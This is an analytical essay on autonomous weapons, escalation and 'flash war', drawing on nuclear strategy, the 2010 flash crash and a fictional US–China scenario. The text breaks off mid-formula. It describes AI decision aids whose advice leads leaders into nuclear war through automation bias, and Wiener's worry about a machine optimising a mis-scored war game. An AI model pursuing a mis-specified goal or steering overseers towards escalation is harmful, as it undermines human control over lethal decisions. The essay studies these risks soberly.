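# Automated war and the nuclear analogy for autonomous weapons

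## What automated war is, and how a war can grow without anyone intending it

Automated war is fighting in which machines do much of the finding, selecting and firing at targets, so that events can move faster than the people in charge can follow. No war has yet been fought entirely this way, but parts of war have been for decades, mostly the defence of ships and bases against missiles. Since 2025, Ukrainian officials have also reported Russian drones that pick their own targets. Much of the diplomacy about such weapons concerns law and ethics, including whether a machine can distinguish a soldier from a farmer and who is responsible when it cannot. Another worry, which predates computers, is that a war can spread or intensify because military plans and systems, once set in motion, leave nobody enough time to stop it. Nuclear strategists spent much of the Cold War on that problem, and people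 who now argue about autonomous weapons borrow many of their terms and examples.

### Autonomous weapons and the "loop"

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. That person still decides whether to switch it on, where to send it and what kinds of thing it may attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon does not require artificial intelligence, only a sensor, some way to process the signal and an explosive charge. During the American Civil War, Confederate forces laid the "Rains Patent", a sheet-iron mine that exploded when a soldier put enough pressure on it. In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn treats such mines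 as early autonomous weapons.

Military writers sort weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses these three labels, as does most of the literature.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as is usually the case with remotely piloted drones. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia and picked the final targets on their screens. If the radio signal dropped, the drone's software could correct its flight path and finish the attack on the target the operator had chosen, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

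With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person vetoes it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile or aircraft by itself while a sailor watches. Klare (2019) points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that it cannot go looking for enemies and that operators are always there to take over. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx alongside the American Aegis and Patriot air defences, which can also fire under set conditions without a person triggering each shot.

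A person who is out of the loop can neither approve an attack nor stop it in time. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a cross between a drone and a missile) that dates from the early 1990s. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains that humans decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match must be, while the Harpy selects the particular radar it destroys.

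Governments and writers use these labels differently. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a supervised weapon as autonomous too, since nobody has to act for it to fire. Other writers call a weapon autonomous only if nobody supervises it. In Geneva, government experts discussing the subject under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, removed the verb "identify" from their draft definition in May 2025 and restored it in December. They adopted a common description by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair reported at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but states have not put it into a treaty.

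A weapon's hardware also doesn't settle whether it is autonomous. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a person back in the loop. Just Security concludes from this that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. That makes claims about battlefield use hard to check. A 2021 United Nations report led some analysts to conclude that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating troops in Libya without an operator, but the manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a munition that Russia fielded in February 2025, as able to find and attack targets without an operator. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed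 it to fly to the area, but Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage believe that onboard software chose the object it hit, according to reporting by *The New York Times* relayed in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*. Wreckage can show that a drone carried no equipment for remote piloting, but it is weaker evidence of what the software was choosing between.

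Speed and the lack of human supervision are separate problems, though this debate often conflates them. The Harpy can circle for hours before it attacks, but nobody approves the attack, while the Phalanx fires within seconds under constant human watch. The two problems combine when a person can veto an attack but has no time to do so. A typical human takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something seen, by Kallenborn's figures, and judging whether to fire takes longer. One vehicle-defence system made by the German firm Rheinmetall reacts to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond. A crew with an off switch can shut down such a system before or after the first shot, but it is out of the loop for the shot itself, even if the manual describes its role differently.

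Speed was also the official reason for reducing human control. In its 2012 rules, the Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons to protect crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. It barred those weapons from selecting humans as targets.

### One border incident, told three ways

A conflict escalates when its intensity or scope increases, for example through heavier weapons, new kinds of target, more territory or larger aims. Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. A hypothetical case shows the difference.

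Two countries, Eastland and Westland, have skirmished for a week across the river that divides them. On the eighth night an Eastland weapon destroys a radar station ten kilometres inside Westland. By dawn Westland's aircraft are bombing Eastland's airfields.

Suppose that Eastland was losing the skirmishes, and its government ordered the strike because it knew Westland would regard an attack so far from the river as a serious step. It hoped to frighten Westland into talks. This is deliberate escalation, even though the hope was foolish.

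Or suppose that Eastland's government ordered the same strike to stop the radar from tracking its patrol drones, and considered it a minor act. Nobody in Eastland knew that the radar station also fed the network that warns Westland of missile attack. Having lost part of that warning, Westland's leaders concluded that a much larger attack was coming and tried to strike first. This is inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not foresee that the other will regard the act as crossing a line.

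Or suppose nobody in Eastland's capital ordered a strike. A local unit launched a loitering munition to patrol its own side of the river, but a navigation fault carried it across, where it detected a signal that matched one in its target library, and attacked. This is accidental escalation, in which fighting grows because of an act no leader ordered.

Much of the trouble is that the three nights look the same from Westland. The radar is gone, and the government has to guess why. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a deliberate strike, but not an inadvertent one, because Eastland did not realise that it was making a dangerous choice. Knowing what the radar was for would have helped Eastland, but Westland had sound military reasons not to reveal it. Reliable equipment, clear rules on when to fire, and discipline over local units help prevent accidents. These remedies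 can conflict, since forces on high alert to deter a deliberate attack have more opportunities for an accident.

History has cases of each, often mixed, but practically none of an accident shrinking a war. In 1950 American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the Korean War if United Nations forces kept advancing north. China then entered the war. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities in earnest.

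Autonomous weapons don't fit neatly into this scheme. If the navigation in the third version had worked, but an officer had drawn the patrol area slightly too large, so that it included the far bank, the attack would still be an accident by the definition, because the order was only to patrol. But the munition would have worked perfectly, so better maintenance would not have prevented the attack.

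### When waiting looks dangerous

Westland bombed the airfields because it feared what would happen if it waited. Strategists discuss that fear in terms of crisis stability. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems close. It is unstable when each side believes that whoever waits will lose the means to fight back. Two governments that would both prefer peace may then still go to war, each to avoid striking second.

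With nuclear weapons, stability depends largely on the second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles with four warheads apiece, all in silos whose positions the other side knows. An attacker could fire 50 missiles, aim two warheads at every enemy silo, destroy nearly all the enemy's missiles and still have 50 of its own left. Striking first would give it a large advantage. If each state instead kept half its missiles on submarines that the other could not find, even the best first strike would leave the enemy 50 missiles, with 200 warheads, for retaliation, and the attacker would gain nothing worthwhile.

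A state that doubts its nuclear missiles would survive an attack can instead plan to launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but somebody has to decide within minutes whether to fire, relying on sensors that could be wrong.

Conventional weapons can also upset this balance. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that in a conventional war in Europe, NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines might make Soviet leaders fear a nuclear first strike and tempt them to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. Klare applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. If Russia or China believed that swarms of American drones could find and destroy their missile submarines and mobile launchers, they might feel pressure to launch their missiles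 as soon as they detected a swarm. This could happen even if the drones could not find submarines, as long as a government believed they could.

### How the time for decision shrank

Worry about speed has developed in stages, each tied to a particular technology. The time scales below are rough, typical values.

| Technology | What changed | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Railways and telegraph, from the mid-19th century | Mass armies could reach a frontier by timetable, and orders could cross a continent at once | Days |
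| Radar linked to computers, 1950s | Computers combined radar reports of approaching bombers and directed fighters towards them | Hours |
| Ballistic missiles, from the late 1950s | A warhead could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour | Minutes |
| Automatic ship and missile defences, widespread from the 1980s | Guns and interceptors could fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order | Seconds |
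| AI-guided drones, 2020s | Software on board could recognise a target and attack it, even under radio jamming | Seconds or less; none if the drone has no radio link |

The rows of the table describe different people making different decisions, so the right-hand column doesn't show a single decision getting faster. In 1914, emperors and ministers had days to decide whether to mobilise for a European war. In the missile age, a head of state has minutes to decide, and a sailor at a console has seconds to decide about one incoming missile. No technology in the table has forced a government to choose between war and peace in a second. Much of the argument is about whether the quick decisions at the bottom can force the slow ones at the top.

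People who fear automated war think a war can grow without anyone intending it. Two automated forces might attack each other so quickly that ministers would meet too late to prevent a war and could only manage it. Others argue that speed only hastens what governments have already decided to do, and that a government that does not want a war will find a way to stop. History offers good initial support for this second view. Truly inadvertent wars are rare, as CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observed, and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. But people took nearly every step in those wars, and the evidence bears more on how wars start than on how they grow.

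There is also disagreement about whether people have been correcting machines or the reverse. Those who want people kept in the loop point to cases like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of American missiles to be false. Advocates of military AI reply that people, unlike machines, get tired, frustrated and overconfident. Both sides can cite real incidents, so the useful question is why a person was able to catch the error in some cases and not in others.

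Nuclear history may not be the right guide for autonomous weapons. It offers the longest record of governments trying to keep fast and dangerous weapons under control, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. But they built their safeguards around warheads they could count, guard and lock, and only nine states have such warheads today. Kallenborn notes that an autonomous weapon is simple enough to make as a classroom project.

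## The argument that machine speed takes war out of human hands

The fear that a war between machines could outrun the governments formally in command of it is decades older than AI-guided drones.

### Criticism that comes too late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argues that machines can act too fast for people to step in. He was answering the common reassurance that people can always intervene because a machine can only do what they built it to do. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished, when criticism no longer mattered. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

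Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because the operators of a fast machine would not learn in time that they should press it. He thought they would be much like a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but still fall over because he gets no signal about where his legs are.

The best learning programs of the day played checkers, and after 10 to 20 hours of practice they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. These machines would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough nuclear wars to train them would probably leave nobody alive. What they learned would then depend on how the games were scored. If the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed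 the country.

A badly chosen goal and machine speed are separate worries. A machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous even if it took a week over each move. Speed adds to the danger because it leaves people less time to notice what the goal is. Wiener's evidence for both worries was a board game, and he generalized from it.

Paul Virilio, a French theorist of cities and war, was more concerned with what speed did to the state. In *Speed and Politics* (1977) he argued that missiles were leaving less and less time for political decisions. He estimated that each superpower had about fifteen minutes' warning in 1962, and that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the Americans' warning to thirty seconds. He thought the arms agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 was more an attempt to save some minutes for human judgement than a limit on weapons. He expected automatic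 defences to take the decision away from heads of state if warning fell below a minute. His figures are loose, since a missile from Cuba would have needed ten minutes or so to reach Washington, and heads of state still hold the decision nearly fifty years later. But his idea that a treaty might protect decision time as well as limit warheads has held up better than his forecast.

In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, Thomas Adams (2001) applied the argument to ordinary battle. He predicted weapons too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for people to follow. People would still choose the aims of a war and when to start it, but they would rely more and more on information from automated systems. This could happen without any government deciding that machines should run a war,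 as long as governments kept buying whatever worked best.

### How rivals could arrive at a flash war

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer give the fullest version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban, so they write as advocates. Their argument has four steps, from ordinary military competition to a war that nobody chose, and the later steps have less evidence.

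Rivals gain from reacting faster, which is why guns like the Phalanx already have an automatic mode. A remotely piloted aircraft sends pictures to its operator and waits for an order. A drone that decides on board avoids this delay, which could be enough to win a fight against a remotely piloted one. Altmann and Sauer think people could still take part wherever a few seconds' delay for communication, or a few minutes for thought, would not mean defeat.

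Each side therefore delegates more. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate authority only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that Washington would then have to decide how best to compete. When Altmann and Sauer wrote, they could still say that autonomous weapons were not yet operational. Ukrainian accounts of the Russian V2U drone suggest that some delegation has happened since, but they are weak evidence of a race for speed, because jamming gives an army a reason to let a drone choose its own target even when speed doesn't matter.

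The next step in the argument is that two states' delegated systems meet. Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two swarms operate close together, each with software that must evade or counter-attack within a split second or risk losing the swarm. The software could mistake sun glinting on metal for a rocket flame, and a sudden turn by the other swarm or a simple malfunction could look like the start of an attack. This step rests on reasoning, because there is no well-documented case of two states' swarms setting each other off in this way.

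Nobody has tested the two sides' systems together. An air force can test its software against copies of itself or a guess at the enemy's, but it has no access to the enemy's actual software, and neither side wants the other to learn how its weapons will respond. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody could predict what two fully autonomous swarms would do to each other. The gap in testing is clear, but the claim that the result would be escalation is an inference. Two swarms with badly matched programs might also fail to engage or withdraw.

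The argument applies only to wars in which both sides have such weapons. Altmann and Sauer would not expect these mechanisms to operate if a state with swarms attacked one without them.

The outcome is usually called a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crashes of automated stock markets. Paul Scharre of CNAS has done much to spread the term. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he reported that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. American writers have often quoted the phrase. Delegation to machines depends on what rivals believe about each other, so a Pentagon planner who reads the phrase could conclude that China has already decided to delegate, even though an academic's speculation is far from a procurement plan.

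### Ten exchanges in ten hours or in ten seconds

Altmann and Sauer point out that programs already drive each other to absurd results in civilian life. In April 2011 an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon because two booksellers had left their pricing to software. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed, worked out the rules. Once a day one seller's program set its price slightly below the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other program then set its price at about 1.27 times that figure, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and would need to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule was sensible enough by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day until one of the sellers intervened.

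The growth came from the two rules, not from speed. The programs acted only once a day, so either bookseller had ample time to stop them.

A simple model of a war behaves the same way. Suppose Eastland attacks Westland with 10 drones, and each side then responds to every attack with 1.5 times as many drones. Westland sends 15, then Eastland sends 22 or 23. After ten responses, the attacks have grown by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, and the latest involves about 577 drones.

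If each exchange takes an hour, this takes ten hours. A cabinet that needs three hours to agree on a ceasefire can call one when the attacks have grown to about 3.4 times their original size. If each exchange takes a second, the same growth takes ten seconds. If Eastland had 5,000 drones, it would use them all within fifteen seconds, long before the cabinet could agree on a ceasefire.

Speed shortens the time people have to stop violence from growing, but it does not cause the growth, which depends on whether each reply is larger than the attack it answers. If both sides answered with 0.8 times what they received, ten exchanges would shrink the violence to about 11% of its first level, and faster machines would only make it shrink sooner. A government could therefore make its weapons safer by making them respond less strongly, without slowing them down.

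Speed may still affect the size of the replies indirectly. An officer with an hour to decide can conclude that an attack was probably a mistake and respond with less force, or not at all. A programmer has to write the rule months earlier, without knowing what the attack will look like, and may well choose a strong response to be safe. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it. In the model, drones also arrive as soon as they leave. Real drones take minutes or hours to fly, and this delay is one of the main objections to the idea of a flash war.

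### The five-second pause

The best-recorded case of fast programs doing harm together occurred in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff from two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the afternoon. Much of the activity took place in a single product, the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

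At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' description, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

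It sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, described a final drop of 12.75 points, more than 1% of the contract's price, in about half a second.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave buyers time to come back. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its account.

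The pause applied only to the E-mini. Some prices kept falling elsewhere, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared that afternoon with the three days before it, second by second, and found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. They had never been willing to hold large positions. All the firms that stood between buyers and sellers during the day held a combined net position of no more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. This supports Altmann and Sauer's argument better than a malfunction would, because the harm arose from programs doing what they normally did. But people also played a large part, since somebody at the fund chose to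 sell that much in one afternoon through a program that sold regardless of price.

War has no equivalent of the exchange. Every order for an E-mini has to pass through one company's computers, so the company can halt all trading by halting its own machines. Traders accept this because they cannot trade there otherwise. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did by cancelling many of that afternoon's most extreme trades. No computer stands between Eastland's drones and Westland's, and nobody can undo the explosions they cause. If Eastland pauses its drones and Westland does not, Westland can attack for five seconds without return fire. Altmann and Sauer write that such pauses work where some authority can enforce shared rules on everybody, and states have no such authority over them.

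### The fear of striking second

Speed might also start a war before any machine had made a mistake, by making governments afraid to wait. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear can increase the other's. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he suspects that the other is about to shoot for the same reason.

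An example with invented numbers shows how weapons affect the decision to strike first. Westland loses 100 if Eastland strikes first and nothing if neither side strikes. If Westland strikes first, it loses 60 through retaliation and its own casualties, whether or not Eastland was planning an attack. If *p* is the chance that Eastland will attack, Westland loses an average of 100 × *p* by waiting and 60 by striking, so it loses less by striking when *p* is above 60%.

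Schelling's own formula gives the same answer. It compares the loss from attacking when no attack was coming, here 60, with the extra loss from waiting when one was, here 100 − 60 = 40. Striking is the better choice when the odds of an attack exceed 60 to 40.

If faster weapons let Westland destroy more of Eastland's forces in the opening minutes, so that striking first meant a loss of only 30, the threshold would fall to 30%. A government that put the chance of attack at 40% would then strike when it would previously have waited, although neither country had become more hostile. Altmann and Sauer give three reasons to expect a change in this direction: autonomous weapons put fewer of the attacker's own soldiers at risk, they can be cheap, and swarms are hard to defend against because they can come from many sides at once.

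The threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses, though, and new weapons could change both. If cheap drones also let Westland scatter and hide its forces, so that being struck first meant a loss of 50 instead of 100, the threshold would go back up to 60%. Whether autonomous weapons help an attacker more than they protect a defender depends on the particular forces and places involved, and cannot be inferred from the general argument.

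Schelling looked for a spiral of fear but found none between coolly calculating players. He gave each player a known chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or error. In his main example, the threshold for striking first was 50%. If each player's chance was 20%, both still did best to wait, and the risk grew no larger. If one player's chance was 80%, the other had to strike in self-defence, and the first player, knowing that, struck too. In every case, either both chose to wait or both chose to attack. On this model, faster weapons would have no visible effect for years and then, at some point in a crisis, would determine whether the two sides attacked.

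He did get a spiral once he added imperfect warning systems. Such a system can mistake a plane for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A more fearful government will tell its operators to act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to act on weaker evidence too.

The process may stabilize or escalate out of control, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 5% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 10%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50%, which is safe if the threshold is 60% but disastrous if it is 30%.

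Any weapon that returns fire by itself needs a setting for how much evidence of an attack is enough. Schelling saw that two enemies could both gain by making their systems less sensitive, but would have trouble agreeing to it because neither could see the instructions the other had given. His argument is deductive, and his chapter contains no historical cases. Few leaders in a crisis have calculated the probability of an attack.

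### A war that people approve at every step

The usual answer to these fears is to keep a person in the loop. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an essay by three American officers in the military journal PRISM, opens with a fictional scenario that shows how this might fail. It is set in and around the South China Sea on one morning in May 2024. The United States and China each have a decision aid, a program that collects intelligence and recommends what to do, and neither country deploys a fully autonomous weapon. The American program, EARS, and the Chinese one, AMAS, may not authorise lethal force, but China has let AMAS start preparations by itself in logistics, cyber operations, satellites and power supply.

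| Time | What happens | Who or what is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel, which sinks with a secret weapons package aboard | Chance |
| 04:47 | EARS warns that Chinese supply systems, satellites and railgun sites are becoming active | Preparations that AMAS started automatically |
| 05:05 | AMAS warns of heavy traffic between American command centres | American officials discussing how to respond |
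| 05:15 | Washington orders a show of force | Leaders, on the advice of EARS |
| 05:20 | Beijing orders a limited strike on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases | Leaders, on the advice of AMAS |
| 05:20:07 | EARS reports missiles 73 seconds from the Philippines and recommends a limited nuclear strike | Leaders accept the advice |
| 06:24 | The fighting is over and millions are dead | |

Much of what each program detects is the other side preparing to defend itself. Leaders approve every lethal step, but Price and colleagues compare them to a driver following a map application, which is normally right even though nobody knows how it picked the route. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

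The essay gives one real case of an institution learning to trust a system it could not explain. Man Group, a large investment firm, at first quarantined a trading program because its engineers could not say why it made the trades it did. The firm began using the program after it made steady profits in test runs, even though the engineers still could not explain it. By 2018, artificial intelligence helped manage more than $12 billion of the firm's money. But an investment firm can absorb an occasional bad trade and measure its results every day, while a government would have very few wars by which to judge its adviser.

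The scenario is fiction, including its ending, so it shows that such a war is imaginable but not how likely it is. Researchers have since begun to put language models through simulated crises, which at least produces results that nobody wrote in advance. Events in the scenario also move more slowly than the phrase "flash war" suggests. Thirty-three minutes pass between the first American warning and the Chinese order to strike, which is long enough for the two sides to talk by telephone. Price and colleagues accept that the war would probably not have happened if the programs had recommended talking to the other side, and they suggest building in automatic delays before each escalation.

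They want the United States to lead in the technology rather than give up the programs, because rivals will pursue it anyway. To show why a careful military might field such a system before it was ready, they ask the reader to picture generals telling Congress after a lost battle that they had a program as good as the enemy's but were still testing it.

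## The argument that leaders, not machines, decide on war

In the fictional war over the South China Sea, leaders in Washington and Beijing order the missile launches. Sceptics of the flash war would say that real wars also start on leaders' orders, and that neither bad advice nor a fast computer changes who gives them. A good deal of history supports this view.

### Accidents and the decision to fight

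The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the classic statement of this argument in *The Causes of War* (1973), which covers international wars since 1700. He argued that two countries go to war only when both decide they can gain more by fighting than by negotiating. A stray shot or a frontier clash may come first, but a government that wants peace can treat it as a mistake and accept an apology. Blainey concluded that no war is accidental, although governments often don't intend the war to be long and bloody or to end in their defeat.

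In his essay *The "Accidental War" Question* (2000), the American historian Marc Trachtenberg also doubted that great powers stumble into wars that none of them is willing to accept. One reason for doubt is that danger can make leaders more careful. As a crisis worsens, leaders who want to avoid war have more reason to offer concessions. If war comes anyway, at least one leader probably preferred it to the terms on offer.

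Sceptics even dispute that nobody wanted war in 1914, the usual example of an unwanted war. According to a summary at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians of diplomacy, Trachtenberg found that German, Russian and French leaders all thought war might be better now than later. *The Great Myth* (Keck, 2014) reports the political scientist Dale Copeland's stronger claim that Germany's leaders preferred a world war to a negotiated peace. Michael Howard, a military historian, thought statesmen would have handled the crisis very differently if people had not generally considered war an acceptable way to settle disputes.

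Blainey's claim is hard to disprove, partly because of how he uses words. Almost every war involves an order, so if an order makes a war chosen, hardly any war would be accidental. A Cold War article in The New York Review of Books warned that American and Soviet warning systems might trigger each other, and added that such a war would be "accidental" only in the sense that neither side wanted it. Blainey could call the same war chosen if somebody ordered it.

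He also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. If governments choose to start wars but don't choose how large they become, he has answered the fear that machines will start a war, but not the fear that they will enlarge one.

### Three wars out of 67

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter tested the narrower idea that fear of a surprise attack drives countries into war, as Schelling's householder and burglar might suggest. Reiter called a war pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack very soon. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes a different motive for preventive war, the desire to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the enemy is growing stronger.

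Reiter examined a standard list of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, to identify each attacker's main motive. He found three pre-emptive wars: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began by attacking Egypt. Even these were not accidents, because the governments that struck first out of fear still decided to strike.

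One reason countries rarely strike first is that the one that does looks like the aggressor. RAND points out that the political damage can outweigh even a large military advantage, as it did in October 1973, when Israel decided not to strike Egypt first. In 1914, the French president kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no incident could make France look responsible, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. Another reason is that governments can rarely tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or is only frightened itself, as an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, also called *Striking First* (2003), observes.

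According to the essay, only one of Reiter's three wars, Israel's in 1967, is a clear case in which striking first was right. China feared that American troops would attack it once they reached the Yalu, the river on its border with Korea, but on the essay's account they almost certainly would not have. China's leaders decided to strike first themselves, and if the essay is right, they did so because of a threat that did not exist.

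Three wars out of 67 is about 4.5%. If wars were independent draws from a process that never changed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 13%. Wars don't meet those conditions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Because Reiter's list contains only wars, it can show what share of them began with pre-emption, but not how often a frightened government with something to gain from striking first does so. Measuring that would also require counting the crises in which leaders felt the pressure and held back. Pre-emptive wars can also matter a great deal even if they are rare. World War I, one of the three, killed some 10 million soldiers and 7 million civilians, according to TIME's *What Historians Get Wrong About World War I* (2014).

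Other ways of counting give much larger numbers. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29% of 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive. He combined existing databases instead of judging each war's causes himself, and looked for wars in which a country satisfied with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. He found 15 clear cases and 11 uncertain ones. The attackers in the clear cases had about 45% of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70% for countries that attacked to change the status quo. Lindley used this difference to infer that about eight of the uncertain cases belonged with the clear ones, for a total of 23.

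Lindley's method produces some odd results. It counts the Vietnam War as pre-emptive or preventive because the databases list the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as the country seeking change. By one database's rules, Poland started the Second World War. Lindley left such results alone to avoid seeming to adjust the data to suit himself.

His data cannot be used to separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones, so his estimate does not contradict Reiter's. If both are roughly right, far more wars have started because leaders feared an enemy's future strength than because they feared an imminent attack. This is somewhat reassuring about hair-trigger weapons, but less so about an arms race in artificial intelligence.

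### Who would give up the nuclear decision?

Singer (2026), who writes on military technology, makes the sceptics' case for the present day in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. He thinks no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, mainly for political reasons. He argues that leaders have great confidence in their own judgement. An American president would not let a program choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and voters would probably remove a president who proposed it.

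Singer expects autocrats to be even less willing to let machines decide. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer thinks they found it easy to agree because neither would have considered anything else.

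Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear targeting than in other targeting, because nuclear targets are mostly large and planners usually choose them in advance. In the 2026 war with Iran, by contrast, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and AI helped them find targets and sort them for attack.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that militaries want full control of weapons that can cause mass destruction. Militaries would also struggle to test an automated warning system. It would have to train on simulated nuclear attacks because there are too few real ones to learn from.

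This argument is persuasive about a first strike, but less so about retaliation. A reader of Singer's essay objected that the Soviet Union had already built Perimeter, a partly automated system for striking back if its leaders were dead. The same reader asked whether a president would really not consult an AI if it were the most knowledgeable adviser in history.

It is also unclear whether autocrats are the safest case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that they often distrust their own armed forces, and a ruler who fears his generals might see a machine as a way to keep control. The article suggests that a country's confidence in its second strike matters more. A government with that confidence has little reason to gamble on unproven software, but North Korea or perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted.

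A flash war can happen even if no one delegates the nuclear decision to machines. It requires drones, guns and cyber defences that respond by themselves, and governments have already delegated some of those responses. A leader can therefore keep sole control of nuclear weapons and still get involved only after the fighting that makes their use thinkable has begun.

### Missiles take half an hour however fast the computers are

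Another objection to the flash war comes from physics. A country that plans to launch on warning has until the enemy's missiles land to fire its own. Some of that time goes on checking the warning and some on carrying out the order:

*decision time = warning time − checking time − launch time*

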